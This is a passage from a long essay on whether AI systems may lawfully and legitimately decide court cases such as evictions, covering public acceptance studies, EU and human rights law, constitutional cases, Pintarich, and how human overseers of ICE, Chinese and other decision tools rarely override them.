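Chen and colleagues had asked four further questions that let them examine whether people rate the algorithm lower because it can't sympathise or listen. The questions were whether John felt that he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments, whether the decision-maker understood his perspective, whether it considered all the relevant facts, and how often, from 0 to 100% of the time, it would decide correctly.

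They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. If the algorithm's lower rating came entirely from doubts about its accuracy, people who thought a human and an algorithm equally accurate should also have thought them equally fair. In the second experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap in fairness ratings, and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%. Doubts about whether the decision-maker understood John accounted for 12.0%, and doubts about whether he had a voice for 2.0%.

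These shares are much less certain than the gap itself. The researchers randomly assigned who read about an algorithm, but not what those people believed about its accuracy. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may give it low marks on every question, and the analysis could then count that dislike as a judgment about accuracy. Chen and colleagues adjusted for each person's trust in legal authorities and acknowledge that their remaining assumptions are strong and can't be verified. Even if the four shares can be added together, they leave more than a quarter of the gap unexplained.

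Still, the result is some evidence that the public doesn't share philosophers' worries about understanding. The tenant might well complain first that the machine missed the note. That is a complaint about thoroughness, which she could also make about a careless human.

Chen and colleagues conclude that better machines could close the gap, since people can change their minds about how accurate machines are. I expect that changing their minds would take more than an announcement.

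Participants had read in the bail story that both the algorithm and the human judge could predict "to a very high degree of accuracy", but they still believed the algorithm less.

Opinions may also differ between countries, and Chen and colleagues warn against assuming that their American results apply elsewhere. Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, draws on legal analysis and case studies from Mexico, Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark. She concludes that confidence in courts erodes when their systems are opaque or inherit biases from their data, or when courts delegate decisions without control. She didn't survey anyone, so her work can't show how large these effects are. The American experiments only partly support her conclusion about opacity. Participants preferred decisions they could follow, but they penalised an opaque human about as much as an opaque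 algorithm.

### Will acceptance grow?

Sir Geoffrey Vos, England's outgoing Master of the Rolls and one of its most senior judges, said in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026) that litigants will probably come to trust machine-made decisions once those decisions prove at least as reliable as human ones. Litigants may then prefer a ruling in minutes, at little or no cost, to waiting months or years for a judge. He suggested that this might start with calculations, such as damages for personal injury or the value of a minority shareholder's shares.

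Vos's prediction that people will come to accept AI-made decisions was mainly about litigants who choose a machine, though the headline of Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026) applies it to the public. People who choose a machine are presumably the least likely to object to it. Vos opposes imposing machine rulings on anyone who hasn't consented, and the tenant in the eviction case has not consented to one.

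His examples suit his argument. A court could compare a machine's damages awards with those of experienced judges and publish the results, which might persuade sceptical litigants. Its accuracy in deciding whether something is "out of proportion to the debt" would be much harder to measure, because people disagree about which answers are correct.

Vos's main evidence that people already accept machine decisions is eBay, which he says decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them reportedly without human intervention. This shows that people use the system, but not that they think it is fair. A buyer who thinks the decision was absurd may just give up, since hardly anyone would go to court over a second-hand lamp, and losing a lamp is easier to accept than losing a home.

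In *AI in Arbitration*, a speech he gave in June 2026, Vos predicted that "money will probably prevail" and that some parties will agree to whatever is cheapest. That is a plausible forecast of what people will do, but it concerns a different kind of acceptance from Tyler's. A tenant who picks the free machine because she can't wait for a judge may not feel that she ought to obey its ruling.

Speed may not make people more willing to accept a machine's ruling. In the same speech, Vos pointed out that people take days or months to come to terms with an unwelcome outcome, however quickly a machine produces it. A tenant who gets an eviction order four minutes after filing her forms may doubt that anyone or anything considered them. If thoroughness matters as much as Chen and colleagues' results suggest, a court might even gain acceptance by making people wait for a ruling.

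Acceptance could also grow as younger generations replace older ones. According to Legal Cheek's *Aspiring lawyers will still need to cover core law modules* (2026), Vos warned law teachers against assuming that people who grew up with instant, machine-delivered information understand justice as their elders do. He may be right, but this was an observation in a speech, and people who are comfortable asking a chatbot for advice might still object if an AI judge ordered their eviction.

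England's judges aren't preparing to test the prediction in court. Legal Cheek reports that Sir Colin Birss, who is due to succeed Vos, has issued a position statement under which AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case". Private arbitration will provide evidence sooner, but the American Arbitration Association has a human arbitrator review the AI's draft awards. Strong demand would therefore show only that businesses accept AI rulings reviewed by a human.

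### What a fairness rating can't show

The participants in the robot court experiments had nothing at stake. They read about a stranger's bad luck and rated how fair the procedure was. Someone who has just lost her home may be far angrier at a machine than they were, or so angry about losing the home that she hardly cares who decided. The experiments also did not measure whether participants would obey the ruling. The link between fairness and obedience comes from earlier research on human authorities.

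Both experiments are also dated, since they took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The bail story described a statistical algorithm, not a system that can question a tenant and write her a letter. Vos says that almost every litigant now asks a chatbot about their legal problem before consulting a lawyer. That experience could have raised or lowered people's trust in a machine judge, depending on how good the advice was.

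A more serious problem is that the hearing in these experiments consisted of a few sentences. No algorithm listened to John, and participants were only told that his testimony was taken into account. A court that made the same claim but ignored what people said might get the same increase in fairness ratings, at least until somebody found out. Chen and colleagues recognise this danger, and mention long hearings that never change the outcome and soothing but untrue explanations.

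A court could also gain acceptance by not disclosing that it uses AI. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ric Simmons, who found people sceptical even of human judges who rely on predictive algorithms. If disclosure reduces public support for a court, the court has a reason to be vague about whether a person or a machine wrote the first draft of a ruling.

Flórez Rojas distinguishes trust, a person's willingness to make herself vulnerable to an institution, from trustworthiness, the institution's capacity to deserve that trust. She argues that people who can't understand or challenge an algorithmic decision have to fall back on trust. They are therefore the least likely to notice if their trust is misplaced.

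Suppose the court in the eviction case gives the tenant a hearing like John's. She talks into a microphone about her daughter's treatment, and a week later she receives a clear chart with a tick beside "household circumstances considered". She is upset, but she feels she had her say, and she moves out before the bailiff comes. But the system gave the treatment no weight. Her acceptance of the ruling can't make up for the court's failure to apply the statute's test to her family, nor can it give the machine legal authority if the legislature never did.

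Suppose the legislature has authorised the system, the court has checked its forecasts against hospital records, and a human judge can rehear any case. The system finds that the daughter's treatment will end in six weeks and suspends the eviction until then. The landlord thinks it's ridiculous that a computer can tell him what to do with his own flat, so he ignores the order and changes the locks. The family loses its home six weeks early because he didn't believe he had to obey. His contempt isn't evidence that the ruling was wrong, and a careful judge might have made the same one.

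## Does the law allow a machine to decide a case?

The landlord who changed the locks could be punished for disobeying the AI judge if a statute had made its orders binding. Without such a statute, he could argue that there was no order to disobey, and a tenant could say the same about an eviction. Both would be disputing the AI judge's legal legitimacy. Few laws address AI judges directly, so lawyers have to work from rules written for other purposes, or from rules about court AI whose drafters assumed a human judge would still be there.

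### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, bans a short list of AI practices that doesn't include judging. It treats court AI as "high-risk", including systems intended to assist a judicial authority in interpreting facts and law and in "applying the law to a concrete set of facts". Developers may sell these systems and courts may use them if they meet conditions on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

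A system that decides a case alone arguably doesn't "assist" anyone, so a lawyer reading the word literally could claim that an AI judge falls outside the class and its conditions. A court would probably reject that argument, since it would be absurd to regulate the research tool but not the AI judge.

The legislators came closest to addressing robot judges in recital 61 of the Act, where they wrote that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before a law's first article, where legislators explain their reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and can't justify departing from the articles. Recital 61 is therefore good evidence of what the legislators wanted, but it is not a binding ban on AI judges.

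Article 14, on human oversight, is binding and has much the same effect. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse" the output. Under Article 26, whoever uses the system must give that job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bailiff who must carry out the order doesn't qualify. The Act is best read as ruling out high-risk systems whose rulings no human can change. It is less clear whether the Act allows a machine whose rulings take effect unless a human steps in, because its overseer can have every power that Article 14 requires. A separate problem is that the overseer may not use those powers.

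The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act will exempt some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task. A supplier might claim this exemption for a tool that summarises case files, even one that left out the hospital note.

### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, partly addresses this question. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them, as an eviction order does, or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice treated the article as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected even if they never invoke it.

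*SCHUFA* makes it harder for courts to use the loophole that "solely" seems to offer, which is to have a human judge sign whatever the machine produces. In that case, a German credit agency calculated scores that banks used in deciding whether to lend. The Court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a machine's draft judgment might count as one too if a busy judge signs it unchanged. The analogy is imperfect because the Court was worried that borrowers would be left unprotected, since one company hadn't made the decision and the other couldn't explain the score, whereas a court is responsible for both the draft and the signature.

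Article 22 has three exceptions. One covers decisions necessary for a contract, which doesn't fit a court. Another covers explicit consent, but a tenant summoned to court is hardly free to refuse, and the GDPR's recitals cast doubt on consent given to a public authority that holds most of the power. The third covers decisions authorised by EU or national law, with suitable safeguards for the person affected. Article 22 would therefore let a parliament authorise an AI judge by law, with those safeguards, but it doesn't let a court adopt one on its own initiative.

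That legislation would have to account for the hospital note, because a note about a child's treatment is health data. Even where an exception applies, Article 22 forbids basing an automated decision on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or the processing is necessary for a substantial public interest under a law with suitable safeguards. If a parliament authorised machine evictions without meeting this condition, the machine could lawfully add up the arrears but could not weigh the child's treatment, which the proportionality clause requires it to do.

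### Is there a human right to a human judge?

A law that satisfies the GDPR may still have to comply with human rights treaties. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights both guarantee a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. Neither article expressly requires the tribunal to be human, and the drafters, working decades ago, had no reason to consider the point.

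Margaret Satterthwaite "considers", in the legal part of *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025), that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal already requires access to a human judge. She cites no court or treaty body for that sentence. Satterthwaite is the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, an independent expert who reports to the UN but can't bind its members.

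The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, regards the right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal as absolute. If that right includes access to a human judge, no state could deny it to reduce delays. It is also well established that judges must be free of improper pressure and appear impartial to a reasonable observer. The claim that these requirements call for a human judge is advocacy, though it may turn out to be right.

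Part of the case for requiring a human judge is that the existing definition of independence lists inducements, threats and pressures, which all work on people. Nobody can bribe a language model, but somebody can bribe or pressure the people who build it. Satterthwaite relays the UN Secretary-General's concern that governments and companies could influence judges through the design and training of court AI. This objection is serious when the justice ministry trains the system and is also a party to many of the cases. It is weaker when an independent judiciary owns and tests the system, so it seems to support a rule about who controls the machine more than a rule that the judge must be human.

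The Secretary-General is also concerned that an opaque system might make a ruling impossible to contest, which could violate the right to a fair trial. This too depends on the system and on what kind of appeal the tenant has.

European case law offers a better argument against machine judges. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, meaning technical competence and moral integrity. A machine might be technically competent, but it is hard to see what moral integrity would mean for one. However, the case was about a minister who had bypassed a selection committee, and nobody had asked the Court to rule on machines. A future court could read these criteria as defining what any judge must be, or as describing only the human judges the Court had in mind.

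The same court has long accepted that a body which isn't a proper tribunal may make the first decision if the person can then take the case to a tribunal with full power over the facts and the law. This seems to allow a machine to decide first outside the ordinary courts. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), a criminal case, the Court refused to extend the rule to ordinary courts, which must meet the standard for a tribunal from the start. A government might therefore find it easier to move evictions to a housing agency and let a machine decide them there, with an appeal to a judge, than to use the same software in court.

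The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a newer and more general treaty, requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights and to seek to protect judicial independence and access to justice. Satterthwaite describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and sixteen countries had signed it when she reported. Those duties could support a challenge to an AI judge, but, like Article 6, they don't settle whether a machine may decide a case.

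### What constitutions require

In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling about an autistic child whose family wanted his health insurer to cover the cost of his therapy. A judge in Cartagena had found in the child's favour and copied into his ruling questions he had asked ChatGPT, along with its answers. One question was whether an autistic minor is exempt from fees for therapy.

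The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had already made his decision and worked out the reasons for it before he consulted the chatbot. It held that AI cannot replace a human judge, and that judges who use it must be open about it and check its output. It also required the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines. The ruling is binding constitutional law, so it has more legal authority than any recital or UN report.

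A test based on timing will be hard to apply, though. As with Brazil's drafting tools, an outsider can rarely tell whether the judge reached a decision before seeing the machine's answer. ChatGPT's answer also matched the judge's decision, so the Court did not have to decide what follows when a chatbot's answer changes a judge's mind.

In the United States, Article III of the Constitution seems the hardest legal text to reconcile with AI judges. It vests the federal judicial power in courts whose judges hold office "during good Behaviour" and receive pay that Congress may not cut. Those protections make no sense for software. Someone could argue that a machine doesn't need them, since they exist to make judges independent, but even Volokh thinks a constitutional amendment would generally be necessary.

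Federal judges may delegate much of the work on a case, but not the final decision. In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), a magistrate judge, who lacks the Article III protections, heard the witnesses and recommended a result. The district judge, who had those protections, didn't hear the witnesses again, but the Supreme Court allowed the arrangement because he had to decide the disputed points afresh. By the same reasoning, a court could give an AI the magistrate's role, as long as the district judge really decided those points afresh.

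Most American evictions take place in state courts, where Article III doesn't apply but the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process does. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about what stockyard agents could charge, the Supreme Court said that "the one who decides must hear." Assistants could sift and analyse the evidence, but the official who made the decision had to consider it himself. If a judge signs a machine's eviction order without looking at the tenant's file, it is hard to say that the judge has met this requirement.

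Later due process cases apply a more flexible test. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. A person's home is a weighty private interest. But the test doesn't specifically require a human judge, and if a machine made far fewer mistakes than overworked judges, the second factor would favour the machine.

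In *North v. Russell* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed Kentucky to have a judge with no legal training try a drink-driving case, because the defendant could demand a new trial before a judge who was a lawyer. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let a sentencing judge consider a score from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, but not treat it as determinative. None of these courts was ruling on an AI judge, but their decisions suggest that American courts would probably strike down a final machine ruling in a case with as much at stake as an eviction. It is rather hard to predict what they would do if the machine's ruling came with a right to a free and full rehearing.

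### Rules that courts write for themselves

Rules made by judges have less legal force than a constitution, but they deal with AI far more specifically. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would apply to every court in the country and to tribunals. They are still a draft. The Court's AI committee published them on 3 June and extended the deadline for comments to 15 July. ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Surya Kant was still calling them draft regulations on 1 October. Once they are final, each High Court's chief justice will decide when they take effect in that court and the courts below it.

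The draft would let courts use AI, with written approval and human supervision, for scheduling, transcription, translation, legal research, summarising documents and answering litigants' questions about procedure. It contains a presumption in favour of adopting AI responsibly. But no judgment, order or finding could come from "Algorithmic Decision-Making alone". Any AI output on adjudication or sentencing would be advisory, and a judge would evaluate the matter independently. The draft describes these prohibitions as absolute, so no authority could relax them.

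Several prohibitions would also restrict how human judges use AI. Courts could not use it to score anyone's risk of fleeing or reoffending, or to assess whether to grant bail, which would exclude the kind of algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues tested in New York. They also could not use it to predict how the parties will behave. In the eviction case, the judge couldn't ask a machine whether the tenant would catch up on her rent if she stayed. The judge could perhaps ask whether a move would interrupt the daughter's treatment, since that is a prediction about harm and the daughter isn't a party. The judge would lose AI's help with predictions it might make better than she can, but she would also avoid its mistakes.

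The draft lists document summaries among the permitted uses, which may be hard to reconcile with its ban on "unexplainable" systems wherever they may materially affect someone's rights. The draft defines an explainable system as one that can give a layperson an account of the reasoning, factors and weightings behind its output. A language model can write such an account for any summary, but the account may not be accurate. Read strictly, the ban might rule out using language models to summarise the files of people facing eviction.

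The safeguards also have a gap. Officers must take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it, but the officer responsible may skip verification for reasons recorded in writing, and having too many cases would be such a reason. That officer would still be accountable for the decision and couldn't use a hallucination as an excuse, but accountability helps the tenant only after the decision has been made.

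England and Wales have a shorter and stricter rule. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued a position statement in October 2026 that forbids AI tools to determine outcomes or "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion". According to Legal Cheek, the judge responsible must review, verify and approve every AI output. A steering group will be the only route for approving and overseeing new tools. The statement builds on earlier guidance, including the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), under which judges are personally responsible for everything produced in their name.

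Birss followed this approach himself in 2023, when he used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. He defended it by saying that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. This check works well for a paragraph on an area of law the judge knows, but badly for a summary of a file she hasn't read, because she can't recognise an omission without reading the file.

The English rule will also come under pressure as courts use AI more. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, expects AI to enter every aspect of the work of lawyers and judges. If AI finds the facts, selects the precedents and drafts the reasons, a judge may approve each step in good faith and still decide very little of the outcome herself. Lord Briggs (2026), a UK Supreme Court judge, wants procedural rules for AI in advance, and wants lawyers to identify what the human elements contribute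 to the rule of law before those elements erode. A position statement is a start on such rules, but it is a statement of judicial policy, which Parliament could override with an ordinary statute.

### Is it a decision if nobody made up their mind?

If a court broke all these rules and let a machine issue the eviction order, the order might be an unlawful decision or no decision at all. The outcome of *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, depended on that distinction, although the software involved was no more sophisticated than a mail merge.

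Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014, he owed $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest, and the request went to an officer in Hobart named Celantano. After some telephone calls, Celantano typed details into a computer template. The system produced a letter and sent it without Celantano reading it.

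The letter contained the words "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43" and described that "payout figure" as including an estimate of the interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid in full on the due date. The tax office later told him he still owed the rest of the interest. It twice refused to cancel the interest, and in May 2016 agreed to cancel only part of it. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the letter had already cancelled most of the interest and that the office couldn't decide the same question again.

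Celantano gave evidence that he had decided nothing about the interest. He had wrongly thought he lacked the authority to cancel so much, and had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax itself while the office considered the rest. He couldn't explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter.

All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel the interest needed both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and "an objective manifestation of that conclusion". The letter could be the manifestation, but nobody with the power to cancel the interest had reached a conclusion about it.

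They took this test from an earlier case about a refugee tribunal and acknowledged that it had arisen differently there. The tribunal member had certainly made up his mind, and the dispute was over whether he had done enough to make his decision final. They also accepted that their result might seem unfair and leave people unable to rely on official letters, but they thought the circumstances were unusual and unlikely to recur often.

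Justice Kerr, dissenting, agreed that decisions usually involve a mental process but denied that they must. He noted that an order of his own court is a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended, which is why courts have procedures for correcting slips. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail that test, but Celantano's letter passed because he had the authority and was doing his job. Kerr compared it to a letter that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong, and the official signs without checking.

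He also thought that the majority's rule would let an agency disown a letter it had sent by pointing to what its officer had been thinking. The harm might extend beyond the taxpayer, because the bank had relied on the letter when it lent money. He doubted that such cases would stay rare, since Australian agencies already made bulk decisions by computer, and he wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

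Kerr has the stronger argument about fairness. The majority's test protected the tax office from its own machine's mistake, although it sounds like a protection against automated decisions made without thought. On its natural reading, the letter was worth about $318,000 to Pintarich, and he lost that benefit because nobody had thought about his request. Evidence of what an official was thinking comes mostly from the official, so it was also hard for Pintarich to prove that anyone had.

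There is an argument for the majority's rule. The tax statute allows an official to cancel interest only if satisfied that certain conditions are met, such as that cancelling it would be fair and reasonable, and Celantano had never considered them. If a printed letter could cancel interest by accident, Parliament's conditions would mean little. Similarly, the eviction statute lets the court suspend an order only after comparing the debt with the effects.

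If a court applied the majority's test to an AI judge, the tenant could argue that nobody had decided to evict her. Proving that the machine has something like a mind wouldn't help the landlord, because the majority looked for a conclusion reached by the official or his delegate, and the machine is neither. But if the machine had suspended the eviction, the landlord could make the same argument. He could say that no authorised person had found the eviction disproportionate, and if he won, the family would lose the six weeks it had been counting on.

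*Pintarich* concerned an official's power under a tax statute, so it isn't binding precedent on court judgments, and Kerr's remark about court orders suggests one reason to treat them differently. A legislature can also authorize machine decisions by statute. Kerr noted that Australia's Business Names Registration Act already lets computer programs make decisions that count as an agency's own. Under a similar clause for evictions, the tenant would have to challenge the statute itself, relying on a constitution or human rights treaty that her country's courts can enforce against its parliament.

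Any of these arguments takes time to resolve. A bailiff who receives what looks like a court order doesn't decide whether it is one, and as Kerr observed, many invalid decisions keep their practical effect until a court sets them aside.

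## What happens when human officers cannot override the machine?

The AI Act says that somebody must be able to reverse a high-risk system's output, but it can't ensure that this person ever does so. A human officer may fail to stop a bad ruling because:

- she has no power to override it;
- she has the power, but not the time or the information to use it;
- she can use it only at a cost to herself;
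- she is free to use it and almost never does.

The tenant loses her home in all four situations, but the remedies differ. If an officer lacks the power to override the machine, a legislature can grant it. An overworked judge already has that power but needs another hour with the file. The extra hour would be little help to someone who is sure the machine is right.

The people who cannot override a decision are mostly the officers who enforce it, and they were in that position long before AI. A lack of information is easier to overlook than a lack of power, because the officer may not notice it herself. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about COMPAS, the sentencing judge was free to disregard the risk score, but the company that sold the tool kept its weighting of the factors secret, so he had little basis for disagreeing with the score. A judge may be worse off if her summary of an eviction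 file omits a hospital note, because she has full power to suspend the eviction but sees no reason to do so.

### A tool that stopped recommending release

Some of the best evidence of what officers do with an override comes from US immigration detention. Since 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whom to detain. According to The Intercept (2020), the program weighed factors such as flight risk and danger to the public, and originally had four possible outputs: detention without bond, detention with the possibility of bond, release, or referral to a human supervisor. ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option in 2017.

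ICE's parent department confirmed that the agency's risk assessment tool now recommends only detention. According to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the department said it wanted to align ICE's processes with a presidential order calling for an end to "catch and release". The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) points out that an officer who disagrees with the tool now has to override it manually.

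*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares detention decisions made just before and just after ICE altered its risk assessment software on 5 June 2017. Releases, with or without bond, fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The people in custody are unlikely to have become more dangerous overnight, so the change to the software probably caused the drop.

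Officers could still release people after the change. But Hausman reports that even before it, they had almost never overridden a recommendation to detain, though they had rejected well over half of the recommendations to release. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases, and officers disagreed with it only slightly more often than before. When an officer ordered a release, supervisors were more likely than before to overrule it. ICE had also cut the tool's referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, which removed another occasion for a human to think about the case.

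These officers fit more than one of the four descriptions. They rarely used their power to override the tool, and that power was weak because a supervisor could undo the result. Hausman suspects that their lack of independence helps explain why they deferred so much more than judges do. In one set of American bail decisions he cites, judges rejected over half of a tool's recommendations to detain. He can't say how much of the fall in releases came from the missing recommendation and how much from changes to the flight-risk scores the tool also displayed.

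An administrator could do the same thing to the AI judge by deleting "suspend" from its possible outputs. The proportionality clause would still be in the statute, and a reviewing judge could still suspend any eviction, but every draft she received would order eviction. If she behaved as ICE's officers did, the clause would stop protecting most families without a vote in the legislature. Hausman concludes that agencies should make such changes openly. That would help, but the tenant would still need somebody to notice that the new version of the software could no longer suspend evictions.

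### Explaining a departure to the court's leaders

Formally, Chinese judges are free to ignore AI. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) say that AI may never decide in a judge's place, however far the technology advances, and that every user may decline its help. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March that AI must stay "assistive".

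The same *Opinions* tell courts to develop AI that warns when a ruling deviates from the usual standards. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) uses fieldwork and official documents to describe how the warnings work. The system compares a judge's draft with earlier rulings or administrative guidelines and raises an alert if the draft diverges from them. Some platforms also propose a correction. A judge who wants to keep her version must justify it to the court's leadership before proceeding. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

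News reports have claimed that Chinese judges must consult AI in every case and explain in writing whenever they reject its advice. *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind those reports, describes software that recommends statutes and similar cases, helps generate documents and corrects errors in them, but it sets out no such rule.

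Guidance from 2020 requires Chinese judges to search for similar cases in certain circumstances (Library of Congress, *China*, 2020), but most of what they find isn't binding, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2020). A court must give reasons when a party relies on one of the Supreme People's Court's official "guiding cases". For other earlier cases, it can simply state whether it is following them.

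Requiring judges to give reasons is not in itself a problem. In many countries, judges explain in the judgment why an earlier case doesn't apply, and the losing side can attack that explanation on appeal. In the system Luo describes, a judge explains herself to her superiors, and only if she departs from the pattern. She could overlook the tenant's hospital note and order the eviction without explaining anything, but if she read the note and suspended the eviction, she might have to persuade the court's leaders that this debtor was different while her next case waited.

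*Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* (Papagianneas, 2021) describes a platform at a court in Yibin, Sichuan, that can freeze a case until the court's president allows it to continue. Judges there had resisted supervision, arguing that they should try cases independently, and senior officials worried that supervising them would look like illegitimate interference. The court responded by building the supervision into the software, which records every step.

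The high court in Jiangxi province, by contrast, started with an assistant meant to lighten judges' work. That system also records each decision, so managers can use it for supervision. Papagianneas concludes that both systems reduced judges' discretion, whatever their designers intended.

The alerts may help prevent corruption, which the *Opinions* list among the aims of court AI, since a judge who has taken a bribe will probably depart from the pattern too. It is unclear how much they deter honest judges. Luo gives no figures on how often judges back down after an alert, and Papagianneas relies on an official report whose case studies came from people connected with the courts concerned. Both give good evidence that departing from the pattern can have bad consequences for a judge, but they don't show how many rulings have changed as a result.

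### Powers that officers rarely use

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. Staff can change its result but reportedly do so in only about 3% of cases. In Poland, job centres used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so less than 1% of the time. They reportedly said this was because they had too little time, feared their supervisors, and believed the computer was objective. These reasons correspond to three of the four conditions, and they could not be seen from the override rate alone. The government abandoned the system in 2019.

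A low override rate doesn't prove that the overseers are failing. If RisCanvi were right 97% of the time, staff who changed 3% of its results might be correcting every mistake. To find out, someone would have to check which results they changed. The ICE evidence is stronger because the tool's advice changed abruptly while the people it assessed presumably did not, and the officers kept agreeing with it.

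Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer because it is usually right, is sensible most of the time. A judge who redid every sum that a spreadsheet had got right for ten years would be wasting her time. The habit becomes dangerous when the machine makes a mistake she could have caught. An answer can also sway her even if she has no particular trust in the machine. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite an experiment in which an arbitrary number influenced sentences at least as much as precedent did. The same could happen to prosecutors in Shanghai, where, according to the European Chinese Law Research Hub, a system called "206" recommends similar cases and assists with decisions from pre-trial detention to sentencing recommendations.

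Deciding before consulting the machine, as the Colombian judge in the autism case had done, only partly solves the problem. Nielsen and colleagues describe a study of a Shenzhen court by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li, who found that judges settled on an outcome and then asked a language model to justify it. The model's arguments always supported the outcome the judges had chosen, so the judges could easily overlook errors in those arguments. Luo describes the reverse order, in which judges start from an outcome that the system recommends and look for precedents to support it. Both may happen, and in either case the judge has little reason to go back to the file and look for a note that points the other way.

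Nielsen and colleagues also suspect that judges will turn to language models mainly when a case is hard, which may be when the models are most likely to fail. This hypothesis fits the eviction case. A judge doesn't need help to see that 2,400 is more than 2,000, but a judge unsure whether the harm is out of proportion to the debt might well ask a model for a second opinion and give it more weight than it deserves.

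Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies, which typically let a government use a risky algorithm if a human can review or reject its output. Green argues from research on people working with algorithms that people can't do this reliably. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and seldom know which they are doing. The risk therefore remains, but the algorithm looks acceptable because a person is nominally in charge, so an agency can adopt a tool it could not have defended on its merits.

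Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works in practice. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification.

On this argument, whether an oversight rule does harm depends on what would have happened without it. If a court would have bought the system anyway, a weak reviewer is better than none, as long as she corrects more errors than she introduces. But if the system was approved because a reviewer was promised, that promise leaves the tenant worse off. The second possibility is quite plausible for courts, because officials in many countries defend court AI by saying that a human still decides.

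Green's evidence concerns the kinds of oversight people have tried, so better tools might weaken his conclusion. Nielsen and colleagues propose replacing the chat window, which gives one confident answer, with displays that show several answers side by side. The software could keep the full text of a long file and highlight what seems important, instead of summarising it. The hospital note would then remain on the judge's screen. She could still skip it if the software hadn't highlighted it, so a court would need to test the display on real files before relying on it.

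### The bailiff's duty

A bailiff's job is to carry out the AI judge's orders, not to oversee the judge. The law ordinarily requires him to execute an order that is valid on its face, and it protects him if the order turns out to be wrong. The US Supreme Court set out this protection in *Erskine v. Hohnbach* (1871), a case about a tax collector. It applies if the body that issued the order has the power to decide that kind of matter and the document shows no defect. The bailiff can check the seal, the names and the address, but he doesn't ask whether the judge was right about proportionality. If he refuses to act, a court may punish him for contempt.

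It makes sense that a bailiff can't reconsider a court's order against a tenant. He hasn't read the file or heard the landlord. If he could reconsider the case, both sides would argue it again on the doorstep, and the result would depend on how soft-hearted or easily bribed he was. A tenant who thinks the order is wrong should go back to the court, where somebody can hear both sides.

But the arrangement assumes that a human being has already judged the case, and with an AI judge that may never have happened. The engineers who built the system had never heard of this family. The administrators who bought it approved it for evictions in general, the clerk sealed the order it produced, and the bailiff checked the seal. All of them may have done their jobs properly, but none considered whether interrupting a child's treatment was out of proportion to a debt of 2,400. She may still blame the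 bailiff, since he is the one she can see.

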